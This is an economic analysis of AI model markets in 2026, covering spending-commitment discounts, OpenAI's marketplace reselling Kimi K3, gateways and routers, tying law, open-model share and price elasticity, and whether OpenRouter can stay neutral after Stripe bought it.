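Rivals have a better chance before the customer signs, but a discount on the whole commitment can still be hard to match. Suppose the customer must buy $800,000 of usage from one company and could buy another $200,000 from anyone. The company offers 10% off everything if the customer commits to the full $1 million. The customer would then pay $900,000 instead of $800,000, so the extra $200,000 of usage costs only $100,000. A rival that can compete only for that part has to cut its price by 50% to match the 10% discount.

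Such discounts can have an innocent purpose. Anthropic's computing contracts oblige it to pay for capacity years ahead, and customers' commitments make its revenue more predictable. Customers can protect themselves by committing less, asking for unused credit to carry over, or negotiating the right to spend it on other companies' products.

OpenAI benefits from spending commitments that customers have made to cloud companies. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that Oracle's customers could soon spend Universal Credits on its models and on Codex. Oracle now offers ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks, on the same basis. Google's cloud marketplace began selling OpenAI's models in October, and Amazon's added ChatGPT Enterprise in November. *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that purchases through Google's marketplace count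 towards existing Google Cloud commitments and appear on one invoice. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, told Haranas that cloud companies' customers have already committed "large budgets" to them.

A marketplace listing therefore lets a supplier compete for money that its customers cannot easily spend elsewhere, though the amount may be limited. Amazon's discount agreements, for example, have typically let marketplace purchases cover at most a quarter of a customer's spending commitment.

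### Kimi K3 on an OpenAI contract

OpenAI started its own marketplace on 29 September 2026. It opened with software from 32 partners, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes it as a catalogue of approved products that eligible enterprise customers can buy with part of the money they have committed to spend with OpenAI. One of the partners was DevRev, which makes customer-support software (DevRev, 2026).

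Baseten joined as one of the first hosts of open-weight models. Its customers can use Moonshot's Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, through Codex or OpenAI's API, according to IT之家's *中国大模型首次进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系，Kimi K3接入Codex企业通道* (2026). Baseten promised to run the models on American servers and not keep prompts. According to 新浪财经 (2026), Philip Kiely of Baseten announced that spending on these models would count towards a customer's OpenAI commitment. Customers do not need a separate contract with Baseten, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 enters OpenAI’s enterprise Codex channel and billing system* (2026). Tibo Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, reposted Kiely's announcement, writing that he was proud of it and that openness was the way forward.

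Baseten also sells Kimi K3 through its own API. Suppose both routes charge the same price and a customer wants $10,000 of usage. The customer pays an additional $10,000 if it buys directly from Baseten, but nothing extra if it buys through OpenAI with credit that would otherwise expire, even though Baseten runs the model either way. A competing host outside the marketplace faces the same disadvantage, even if it runs Kimi K3 faster or more cheaply.

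OpenAI's reasons for allowing this are less obvious, because expired credit is very profitable. If a customer lets $200,000 expire, OpenAI keeps the money and supplies nothing. If the customer spends it on a competitor's model, such as Kimi K3, and OpenAI passes on, for example, 90%, OpenAI keeps only $20,000.

OpenAI could recover that loss through larger commitments, because a customer that worries about wasting credit will commit more if it can spend the money in more ways. If the marketplace persuaded this customer to commit an extra $500,000 the following year, and OpenAI earned 40 cents on each extra dollar, OpenAI would gain $200,000. The marketplace also keeps the customer's programmers in Codex when they choose another developer's model. When chips are scarce, using Baseten's capacity can free some of OpenAI's own.

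The arrangement helps Moonshot's model and probably weakens hosts and gateways that OpenAI has not admitted. If OpenAI admits several hosts, they will compete with each other for its customers' credit, but firms outside will still compete against a price of zero. OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Marketplace* makes the new manager responsible for partners' commercial terms and for quality and safety standards. It says the marketplace is for products built "on and with OpenAI's models", which Kimi K3 is not, so OpenAI has already applied this description loosely. But it has become stricter about direct access to its own models. Since 20 November, services that give others this access have needed its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

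TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft's cloud customers could also use Kimi K3 through Fireworks. Amazon then added it to Bedrock, its marketplace for models, and agreed to share the revenue with Moonshot, according to 快科技's *中国大模型首次！Kimi K3进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系* (2026). An open-weight model can therefore reach customers who have committed their spending to different full-stack companies. A host or gateway has to negotiate its own access to each marketplace.

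### Who pays for a free gateway

Several companies include a gateway or router with their other products, or charge very little for one. They can afford this for different reasons.

| Product | Models available | Charge for the routing or gateway | Owner's main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's built-in selection | OpenAI's | None beyond the subscription | Models and applications |
| Amazon Bedrock's prompt router | Two from the same developer | $1 per 1,000 requests at its 2025 launch prices | Online shopping and cloud computing |
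| Microsoft Foundry's model router | Several developers' | A fee on the text sent to it | Software and cloud computing |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | Many developers' | No markup on tokens | Website hosting |
| Ramp's router | Several developers' | None | Company cards and expense software |

OpenAI gains from automatic model selection in ChatGPT because subscribers pay the same whichever model answers, so sending easy questions to a small model saves computing costs. But users may dislike the model chosen for them. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had switched off automatic selection for users on its free and cheapest plans, who would get the fast model unless they asked for another.

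Amazon and Microsoft also rent out computing power, so they can profit when a customer picks another developer's model. Microsoft has since added models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and others to its router. Shub Bhowmick, chief executive of the consultancy Tredence, told Haranas that cloud companies would supply the model routing that developers want. Tredence is a partner of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it has a stake in that prediction.

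Amazon's charge of 0.1 cents per request is lower than OpenRouter's 5.5% fee when the request costs more than about 1.8 cents, and higher when the request is cheaper than that. OpenRouter's fee is about 0.8 cents on the 15-cent coding request used earlier, and about 0.03 cents on a request that costs half a cent. But the two products do different jobs, because Amazon's router only chooses between two models from one developer.

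Vercel and Ramp fund their gateways from businesses unrelated to making models. Suppose Vercel's gateway costs $2 million a year to run, the figure used earlier for a gateway built from scratch. If each customer it attracts to Vercel's hosting brings in $2,000 of profit a year, 1,000 such customers cover the cost. Ramp earns fees when clients pay with its cards. If Ramp kept 1%, a client that put $100,000 of AI bills on a Ramp card each month would bring in $1,000 a month. A good router lowers those bills, and therefore Ramp's fees, but it also supports Ramp's promise to save clients money.

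A customer that spends $100,000 a month on models would pay OpenRouter $5,500 in fees on its standard plan, while Vercel would add no markup. Banning model companies from bundling would not change that difference, so vertical integration is only part of the reason independent gateways struggle to raise their fees. Vercel could add a markup once customers depend on its gateway, but customers can switch gateways fairly easily, and open-source programs such as LiteLLM limit how much anyone could charge.

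### Tying law

American courts first ask whether a supposed tie involves two products. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), a hospital required surgery patients to use one firm of anaesthetists. The Supreme Court treated anaesthesia as a separate product because patients and surgeons often chose it separately. But the claim failed because 70% of the area's patients went to other hospitals, so this hospital lacked the power to force the service on its patients.

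A gateway would probably count as a separate product too, since several firms sell one. A gateway company would have more trouble proving that a developer forced customers to take its gateway, because customers can buy tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic without using any gateway those companies provide, and they can switch to another developer. In 2001 the appeals court in *United States v. Microsoft* also said that judges should weigh the benefits of combining software with an operating system before ruling it illegal. The savings from having one bill and one security review would matter more under that approach.

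The European Commission's case against Microsoft over Teams shows that authorities can demand changes to a bundle that includes a dominant product. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, complained in 2020 that Microsoft was including a competing product, Teams, in its Office suites. In June 2024, the Commission took the preliminary view that Microsoft was dominant in office software and had given Teams an unfair advantage since at least April 2019. Microsoft had already begun selling suites without Teams, but the Commission thought this was not enough.

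In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding promises from Microsoft and closed the case without fining it or finding that it had broken the law. Microsoft agreed to sell suites without Teams at a lower price, let existing customers switch to them, help rival products work with its software and let customers move their messages out of Teams. Most of the promises last seven years, and those on compatibility and moving data last ten.

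The price difference sets how much a rival can charge. If a suite costs €20 with Teams and €19 without it, a rival exactly as good as Teams can charge €1. If the suite without Teams costs €15, the rival can charge €5. After competitors commented on its first offer, Microsoft increased the difference by 50% for some suites.

A similar rule would help an independent AI gateway less. Serving one more customer costs a large cloud company very little, so the company could argue that a customer who declines its gateway should get only a few cents off. The promises on compatibility may be a better precedent, because a gateway company would benefit more from a guarantee that a model's features, such as caching and tool use, work as well through its service as through the model company's own.

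US judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Gemini was not part of that violation, but Mehta included it in the remedies he announced in September 2025 because AI assistants had begun to compete with search and Google could use the same methods to promote its own.

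The remedies bar Google from requiring companies to distribute Gemini in order to license its app store or any other Google app. This prevents a powerful form of tying, because most phone makers outside China could hardly sell an Android phone without Google's app store. Google also cannot stop a partner from carrying a rival assistant. It can still pay for Gemini to be the default, but Mehta's final judgment, in December 2025, limited such contracts to one year. Both sides appealed early in 2026.

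Makers of rival assistants can therefore bid every year for a place on a phone, though they may have to outbid Google. The judgment does not stop Google from building Gemini into its own products, so it does not affect the $14 Workspace plan.

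## How routers and open models put pressure on the integrated providers

Bundles and spending commitments make it expensive for a customer to use a second supplier. Routers and open-weight models reduce that cost, which limits what an integrated company can charge for its own models. This pressure looks overwhelming when measured by the number of tokens that pass through routers. It is still real when measured by what customers spend, but much weaker.

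### From easier switching to lower margins

A tool maker that spends $500,000 a year on one company's model might need $60,000 of engineers' time to move to a rival's. An equally good rival would have to be 12% cheaper for the move to pay for itself within a year, so the current supplier can charge up to 12% more without losing the customer. If the tool maker already uses a gateway, the move might take only $5,000 of testing, and the possible premium falls to 1%. Even with a gateway, the customer may have to change its prompts for the new model and review the security of another host.

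Low switching costs also encourage multi-homing, the use of several suppliers at once. A tool maker that uses two models can move part of its work the day a price changes. Many businesses already pay more than one developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. So at least 28.6% paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI.

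Multi-homing makes demand for each supplier's model more elastic, meaning that sales respond more strongly to price. If a 1% price rise costs a seller e% of its sales, the price P that maximises its current profit satisfies

(P − c)/P = 1/e

where c is the cost of one more unit. With a cost of 2 and an e of 2, the best price is 4 and the margin is 50%. If easier switching raises e to 5, the best price falls to 2.50 and the margin to 20%.

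In this formula, e measures how strongly demand for one seller's product responds to its price. Businesses as a whole may barely change how much AI they buy when prices change, yet quickly leave a particular developer that raises its price. But if no other model can do the job, customers can't use a gateway to switch, and the price stays high.

### Where the profit goes instead

Christensen and Raynor expected profit to move to a neighbouring layer that still limits performance. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to a customer and requires a model and a harness, each of which costs 1 to supply. If several developers sell equally good models at cost and only one firm has a good harness, that firm can charge 9 for it. The same is true of a model developer if only its model is good enough and harnesses are interchangeable. But if both layers become competitive, the customer pays 2 and keeps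 the other 8. Profit can therefore disappear from an industry, so Christensen and Raynor's name for their idea, the "law of conservation of attractive profits", is too strong.

A company can also try to bring about this shift. The programmer Joel Spolsky pointed out in 2002 that demand for a product rises when its complements, the things people use with it, become cheaper, so companies have a reason to drive those prices down. Meta is the usual example in AI. It released its Llama 2 model for commercial use in July 2023 and published several successors. In an open letter a year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue the way it would for a closed developer. He also wanted to avoid relying on another company's closed platform, as Meta had relied on Apple's. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising,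 and cheap models help it build features that keep people on its apps.

The strategy can work even if few people use Meta's own models, because cheap models from other companies serve the same purpose. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama's share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed between 1% and 10% in 2025, while DeepSeek's reached 20%. Alibaba has a similar motive for publishing its Qwen models, because it rents out the computing needed to run them. Meta's own position is less clear-cut now that it sells access to models through an API, because lower model prices also cost it some revenue.

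### Open models on OpenRouter

By late August 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open, as Mills reported in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). OpenAI and Google each had one model in the top ten, and Anthropic had none.

This change was recent. Demirer's group found that open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. In December, Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, wrote that closed developers had not lost their pricing power. By June 2026, open models had 69% of the tokens that Tunguz could classify as open or closed. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models also gained share on Vercel's gateway, where they processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, their first majority there, while the gateway's average price per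 token fell by 23%.

Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, collected about six weeks of OpenRouter data from early August. Roughly 80% of the volume went to models that charged less than $1 per million tokens read, and 3.3% went to models that charged $5 or more. By the price of tokens written, 57% went to models below $1 and 10.5% to models at $5 or above. Much of this difference arises because most models charge several times more for writing than for reading. The higher price of writing still affects the bill, because models that reason at length write many tokens.

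In Selland's data, customers hardly reduced their use of expensive models, but nearly all the growth was in cheaper ones. Volume across the whole platform grew by 68%, while volume in the group priced at $5 or more rose by 2% if one popular model is counted at its starting price. The unadjusted figures show a 34% fall in that group because the model's developer cut its price from $5 to $2.50 and then to $2, which moved it into a cheaper group.

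Anthropic has since returned to the top ten. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, behind two versions of a DeepSeek model and a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

### Tokens and dollars

A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending. If 80 million tokens go to models that charge 30 cents per million and 20 million go to models that charge $5 per million, the cheaper models have 80% of the tokens and 19% of the spending.

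On OpenRouter, a model's share of spending can differ widely from its share of tokens. In April 2026, CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* estimated a month's spending by 30 large applications on the platform. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for $25.1 million of the $74.6 million total, or 34%. At its list price of at least $5 per million tokens, that would have bought at most 14% of the tokens. A cheap model from the Chinese company Xiaomi processed the most tokens, with 15%.

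Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) gives similar estimates for 26 August, the day after Mills reported that Anthropic had no model in the top ten. Claude Platform on AWS, one of the services that sell Claude, brought in $1.73 million that day from 259 billion tokens, or $6.67 per million. A model priced at 20 cents per million would have needed 8.7 trillion tokens to bring in as much, more than half of OpenRouter's daily total at the time.

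The gap is smaller among Ramp's customers. The developers' most capable models accounted for 45% of tokens in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and 69.5% of spending in October, according to Kharazian. If their token share was the same in October, businesses paid about 2.8 times as much per token for these models as for the others.

### Why OpenRouter is not a sample of the market

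People choose OpenRouter because they want to compare models and switch between them, so its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most. Demirer's group describes them as mainly young companies that build apps. Nearly half of their recent tokens went to programming and about 15% to role-play, a mix that few large companies share. A company that has settled on Claude and negotiated a discount can buy directly from Anthropic, and those tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's rankings.

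Some of the volume is also free. When the free period for the Chinese model MiniMax M3.1 Flash ended, its weekly tokens fell by 55%, from 13.7 trillion to 6.2 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. OpenRouter handles far less money than Anthropic earns. At a 5% fee, OpenRouter's August revenue implies customer spending of about $3.2 billion a year, whereas Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May.

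In Ramp's spending records, however, only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI in August used a routing or model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. Even this share overstates the use of open models, because these platforms also sell closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that businesses using these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that paid for it. Of the platform users, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% also paid OpenAI.

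Ramp's figures support the conclusion that few customers have left the two developers completely, but not its broader conclusion that open models are not replacing them. A business that moved 80% of its work to DeepSeek and kept one Claude subscription would still count as a customer of both. The Decoder (2026) notes that Ramp's adoption figures are heavily weighted towards American companies, which may be more reluctant than others to use Chinese models.

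But Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Large buyers have the most to save from routing and can afford to build their own routers, so a low adoption rate among all businesses is only partly reassuring for the labs.

### What economists have estimated

In the earliest of these studies, *Demand for LLMs* (April 2025), Andrey Fradkin used OpenRouter data to track how usage changed when developers released new models. Use of a new model rose quickly and settled within weeks. Some releases mostly drew customers from existing models, while others brought in new use. Fradkin also found that many apps used several models at once.

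The larger study with Demirer, published in December 2025, added records from Microsoft's Azure. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of Azure customers that used more than one model in a month grew from about 25% to nearly 50%, but most of them still did more than 90% of their work on a single model. The researchers interpret this as experimentation. Azure's records are poor evidence about switching between developers, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones Azure offered at the time. A customer that also bought Claude elsewhere would have appeared to use only one developer's models.

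Demirer's group measured the effect of price by comparing hosts of the same open model on the same day, which rules out differences in the model's quality. A host that charged 1% more handled about 1.1% fewer tokens. Part of that drop came from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts when the customer does not choose one. Even so, the response is small for such similar products. By the formula above, it would justify a margin of 90%, whereas Fireworks earns about 50%. Customers probably respond more to price over months than from day to day.

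*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, covers 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly changed, so Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products by developer and quality tier. When a product's price rose by 10%, demand for a typical product of the same kind (open or closed) rose by 1.3%, while demand for one of the other kind rose by only 0.08%. If this is right, a price cut by DeepSeek mostly takes customers from other open models and hardly affects Claude.

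Lisk also found that a product lost only about 0.8% of its sales for each 1% rise in its price. At that rate, a seller that wanted to maximise its current profit would raise its price, because it would sell less but take in more money. Either developers were keeping prices low to grow, or the estimate is too low. The estimate depends on an assumption about how many tokens customers buy outside OpenRouter, and a different assumption raises it to 1.1%.

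The table adds two rough calculations from newer data. In Kharazian's figures, the average token price fell by 21% in a month while AI spending rose by 1.65%. If both figures cover the same purchases, the number of tokens bought rose by about 29%. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell by 39% and spending rose by 8%.

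| Source | Data | What buyers could switch between | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | OpenRouter, 2025 | Hosts of the same open model | −1.11 |
| Lisk | OpenRouter, August 2025 to February 2026 | Groups of models | −0.78 |
| Kharazian | Ramp's customers, October 2026 | More or less AI use overall | About −1.07 |
| EconoTimes | Paid tokens, November 2026 | More or less AI use overall | About −1.18 |

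The newer figures measure something different from the academic ones, although the numbers look close. Token use was growing anyway, which makes customers look more responsive to price than they are. The average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models, even if no developer changes a price. The two series also cover different buyers, since EconoTimes puts October's growth in spending at 40%.

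*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) finds that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, about the same discount as in an earlier version of the study. The earlier version also found that the average price paid per token was roughly stable in 2025, because customers used falling prices to buy better models. That no longer seems to be true. The average token price paid by Ramp's customers fell from $1.15 per million in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, so they were keeping more of the savings.

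The rise of open models is consistent with Lisk's finding that they compete mostly with each other. In the last week of his data, all the models he followed processed 9.9 trillion tokens. In the week to 1 November 2026, the nine American models in OpenRouter's top 20 processed 38.5 trillion, according to DoNews. The American models' share fell even as their volume multiplied. Much of the open models' growth must therefore have come from work that nobody had previously sent to OpenRouter, though some of that work might have gone to closed models if open ones had not existed.

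### Price cuts and growing use

The labs have cut prices sharply. OpenAI reduced the price of its small model Luna by more than 80% (Tunguz, *A Change in AI Strategy*, 2026). In September it released new versions of Luna and the larger Sol that lowered costs for its top business customers by 50%. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same day and said it cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5 (Mills, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, 2026).

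Open models were probably only part of the reason the American labs cut prices. Ramp wrote in the summer that the lack of broad price cuts was a sign the labs were not losing much business, and the cuts soon followed. Yet Ramp attributes the fall in its average price to these cuts and to customers choosing the labs' own cheaper models, such as Claude Sonnet. The labs also undercut each other. SpaceX's Grok 4.7 lost most of its price advantage within 24 hours of its release.

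The labs could withstand this pressure by keeping the hardest work, selling through their own applications and gaining as cheaper AI increases total use. Matan Grinberg, chief executive of the routing company Factory, told Mills that there could be several winners because routers bring the labs' models to more users. He has an interest in saying so, but the evidence on hard tasks partly supports him. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months and that either kind can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The labs can therefore charge more for longer tasks, as long as they keep releasing better models. Their applications also protect them, because no outside router can redirect a question typed into ChatGPT.

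Revenue figures support the argument about growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Open models were taking over OpenRouter's rankings in the same months. OpenAI earned about $2 billion a month in March and $10 billion in the third quarter. Tunguz puts its annualised revenue near $70 billion by early October, which is hard to reconcile with third-quarter revenue equivalent to $40 billion a year unless sales jumped at the end of the quarter.

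More recent growth is weaker. In October, Ramp's customers increased their token spending by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Peterson calculates that, on his more favourable assumptions, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 31% a year for ten years, and Anthropic's by 23%, to justify their valuations in the spring. Those rates are equivalent to about 2.3% and 1.7% a month. The October increases were smaller, but one month of spending by mostly American businesses is weak evidence about ten years of worldwide sales.

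To keep its profit when prices fall, a lab also has to sell more tokens. If it sells tokens for $10 that cost $2 to produce, it earns $8. If it halves the price, it earns $3 and has to sell about 2.7 times as many tokens to earn the same profit. If its costs halve too, it has to sell twice as many.

Published margins do not yet show whether this is happening. Anthropic's reported computing costs and OpenAI's operating loss both include research, so a lab's margin on API sales could be falling or rising without any visible change in these totals.

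If competition from open models lowered the integrated providers' margins, they would need much more revenue to be worth the same. With a discount rate of 15%, Peterson finds that OpenAI would need about $800 billion of revenue in the tenth year if it eventually kept 40% of revenue as cash, and $1.32 trillion, about two-thirds more, if it kept 25%.

### Selling a rival's model

Some labs have begun to offer customers other companies' models. OpenAI's marketplace sells open-weight models that Baseten hosts, and Elon Musk has said that SpaceX's Grok bot will use whichever model is best for a task, according to Tunguz. Tunguz argues that when models are interchangeable, the company that controls the interface wins, and that reselling earns high margins because someone else pays for the computing.

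A lab that resells open models may earn a high margin, but on small amounts. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a lab's models, the lab earns $60 of that, and an open model could do 40% of the work for a fifth of the price. The lab earns $24 on that 40% when its own models do the work. If it resells the open model for $8 instead and keeps 10%, it earns 80 cents.

Whether the lab should do this depends on what the customer would do otherwise.

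| Lab's choice | Customer's response | Lab's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to carry the open model | Stays and uses only the lab's models | $60.00 |
| Refuse | Moves the easy work elsewhere | $36.00 |
| Refuse | Leaves completely | $0 |
| Carry the open model | Moves the easy work but stays | $36.80 |

If the customer would either stay or leave completely, the lab gains from carrying the open model when the chance of leaving is above 39%. If the customer would move only the easy work, the lab gains just 80 cents, plus whatever it can learn from seeing which tasks the customer gives to the open model.

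By carrying Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, OpenAI therefore concedes that customers can and will get easy work done more cheaply elsewhere. Both are cheap open-weight models, and OpenAI has not added Claude to the catalogue, so it is not conceding that its own best models are interchangeable. It gives up most of its profit on easy work to keep the customer's account, the harder tasks and programmers' habit of working in Codex. This trade will look worse if open models keep closing the gap, because each improvement moves more of the customer's work from models that earn OpenAI 60 cents on the dollar to models that earn it 10.

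## Who owns the router, and whether it can be neutral

A lab that resells other companies' models usually earns much more when customers use the lab's own models. If a customer also lets that lab choose the model for each request, the lab has an incentive to pick its own even when another would suit the customer better, and the customer may never notice. Independent routers advertise that they have no such incentive. Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter in 2026 raised the question of how anyone could verify that claim.

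### A definition that customers can test

A router is neutral if its choice depends only on the request, the customer's stated aims, and the price and performance of the available models and hosts. The owner's profit and any payments from suppliers must make no difference. A biased router adds a third term to the earlier formula, in which λ sets how much cost counts against quality:

q(m, x) − λc(m) + βπ(m)

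Here π is what the owner gains when model m gets the request, and β is the weight the router gives to that gain. Neutrality means that β is zero, so a neutral router keeps making the same choices if a supplier starts paying it a commission and nothing else changes.

A neutral router can still choose models badly. One that picks at random would pass a neutrality test, and several routers in the published evaluations chose poorly without favouring any provider. Bias shows up as mistakes that tend to increase the owner's profit.

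The definition also depends on customers stating their aims. Mills reports that companies can set a router's priorities for cost, speed and performance and say which providers they trust with their data. Customers who don't change the settings get the router's default λ, and a router that charges a percentage fee earns more if that default favours expensive models. Neutrality also depends on the catalogue, because a router can choose fairly among the models it lists but leave out its owner's best competitor.

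### When bias pays

A router that charges a percentage fee earns two fees if it tries an unsuitable cheap model before a suitable one, but it may lose customers by doing so. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models the same trade-off for an intermediary that knows which of two stores suits each customer and earns money from every visit. If the intermediary sends some customers to the wrong store first, they visit both and it gets paid twice. But customers expect this, so fewer of them use the intermediary.

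The trade-off is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a router earns f per task and an extra g on each task that it diverts to a favoured model. If it diverts a share s of tasks, bias pays as long as the share of customers it loses is below

sg/(f + sg)

On a 10-cent task, a 5% fee makes f 0.5 cents. If a supplier pays a 10% commission, g is 1 cent. A router that diverts a tenth of its tasks to that supplier then gains unless it loses more than 17% of its customers. If the router belongs to a lab with a 60% margin, g is 6 cents and the threshold rises to 55%. The lab has more to lose if the router would have sent many tasks to its model anyway. If that share is 30%, the threshold falls to 21%, assuming that customers who leave the router stop buying the model altogether.

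*Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) finds that a new competitor reduces diversion when the two platforms are close substitutes. When they are moderately different, it increases diversion, because customers become harder to attract and each platform tries to earn more from those it has. Basic gateways are close substitutes, so competition should restrain them. It should restrain a cloud company's router less, because that router comes with the customer's existing contract and access rules.

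Their results also favour routers that charge a fixed fee, because a platform that charges customers for access has less reason to divert them than one that cannot charge. A platform that pays customers to join has even more reason to divert them than one that cannot charge. Ramp offers free routing through 2026 and $26 in model credits, which amount to a small payment to join. The economic model is about advertising, so it does not show that Ramp's router is biased, but it is a reason to look at how a free router earns its money.

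A router also benefits if it can prove its neutrality. Hagiu and Jullien point out that a platform that could change its policy after customers joined would divert them as much as possible. Customers would expect this, so the platform does better if it can commit to a limit or build a reputation for one. A router's promise of neutrality does little to create that commitment or reputation if outsiders cannot check it.

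Bias can leave customers better off. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2017), de Cornière and Taylor argue that the effect depends on whether sellers' and customers' interests align or conflict. When they conflict, as they do over price, the favoured firm charges more and customers lose. When they align, the favoured firm invests more than its rival, and customers may gain. A host that was sure of a router's traffic might buy more chips and answer faster, or it might raise its price. A customer who suspects favouritism should therefore check whether the favoured host has improved its service or raised its price.

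### The sale of OpenRouter

OpenRouter raised $113 million in May 2026 at a $1.3 billion valuation. Alphabet's CapitalG led the round, and the venture arms of Nvidia, ServiceNow, MongoDB, Snowflake and Databricks joined it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenRouter raises $113M to bring order to enterprise AI inference routing* (2026). Some of OpenRouter's owners therefore had related businesses that its routing could affect, although a minority investor has much less influence than a parent company.

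In late July the Wall Street Journal reported that Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for around $10 billion. The two companies announced an agreement on 19 August without giving a price. Riley lists press reports of more than $7 billion (Bloomberg), $7.5 billion (New York Times) and more than $8 billion, mostly in stock (Axios). Stripe's shares don't trade on an exchange, so the reports may differ partly over what the shares are worth. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) reports that the New York Times's figure included $1.5 billion for the founders and $6 billion for investors. At that price, investors in the May round made more than five times their money in three months.

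OpenRouter was Stripe's largest acquisition, according to The Stack's *Stripe acquires OpenRouter, setting up a battle for AI routing business*. OpenRouter expected the deal to close within weeks, but it took almost twelve weeks. Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026) dates the announcement of its completion to 10 November.

Both companies promised that the router would stay neutral. OpenRouter said that its name, product and plans would not change, and that its commitment to treating models equally "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company". It said it would continue to route requests solely by what is best for the user. In Stripe's announcement, OpenRouter's chief executive, Alex Atallah, said both companies were built to be neutral infrastructure. These are statements of intent, and a customer could not easily show that OpenRouter had failed to honor them,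 because there is no agreed way to measure what is best for the user.

State of AI's *OpenRouter Was Never Neutral* (2026) argues that OpenRouter lost less neutrality in its sale than people think. Customers had assumed that it was neutral because its shareholders had no reason to favour a model, but no audit, published routing weights or contract supported that assumption. The article doesn't accuse OpenRouter of bias. Its claim that CapitalG did not care which model won is too strong, since CapitalG's parent makes Gemini.

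The same article objects that Stripe already processes payments for the labs whose models OpenRouter ranks and sells. Forrester also describes Stripe as being on both ends of the transaction. Stripe owns no model, so it earns no model profit from diverting a request. The more realistic danger is pressure from a large client. Suppose a lab with $40 billion of annual revenue collects a quarter of it through Stripe at a negotiated fee of 1%. Stripe would earn $100 million a year from that lab, compared with about $160 million from all of OpenRouter. If the lab threatened to move its payments elsewhere, Stripe would have a reason to favor the lab's models, and the favoritism would not appear as a commission in any account.

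Stripe's position may also affect which models OpenRouter carries. State of AI reports that in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested requiring American companies to tell customers when they use Chinese models. A large payments company has more to lose from a dispute with the Treasury than a start-up does, and Chinese models account for much of OpenRouter's traffic.

### What the price says about routers

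State of AI calculates that Stripe paid about 140 times OpenRouter's annualised revenue, but it uses a revenue figure from the spring. Based on August revenue, the multiple was closer to 50, which is still very high.

OpenRouter might be worth $7.5 billion by itself if it keeps growing. If investors eventually valued it at 20 times its annual profit, it would need to earn $375 million a year to justify that price. With a 30% profit margin, that takes $1.25 billion of revenue. At a 5% fee, customers would have to spend $25 billion a year through it, about eight times the August rate. OpenRouter's revenue had already grown about eightfold since the end of 2025, so growth on that scale is possible. If free gateways pushed the fee down to 2%, however, customers would have to spend $62.5 billion a year.

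Stripe can also earn money from OpenRouter in ways that an independent owner could not. In January 2026 Stripe completed its purchase of Metronome, whose software bills customers by usage. OpenRouter records what an AI company spends on models, and Metronome records what that company charges its own customers, so Stripe can sell both as one service. *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that OpenRouter's business may be destined to become a commodity and that this is "kind of the point". Stripe can accept a low fee for routing if it makes its money from other services.

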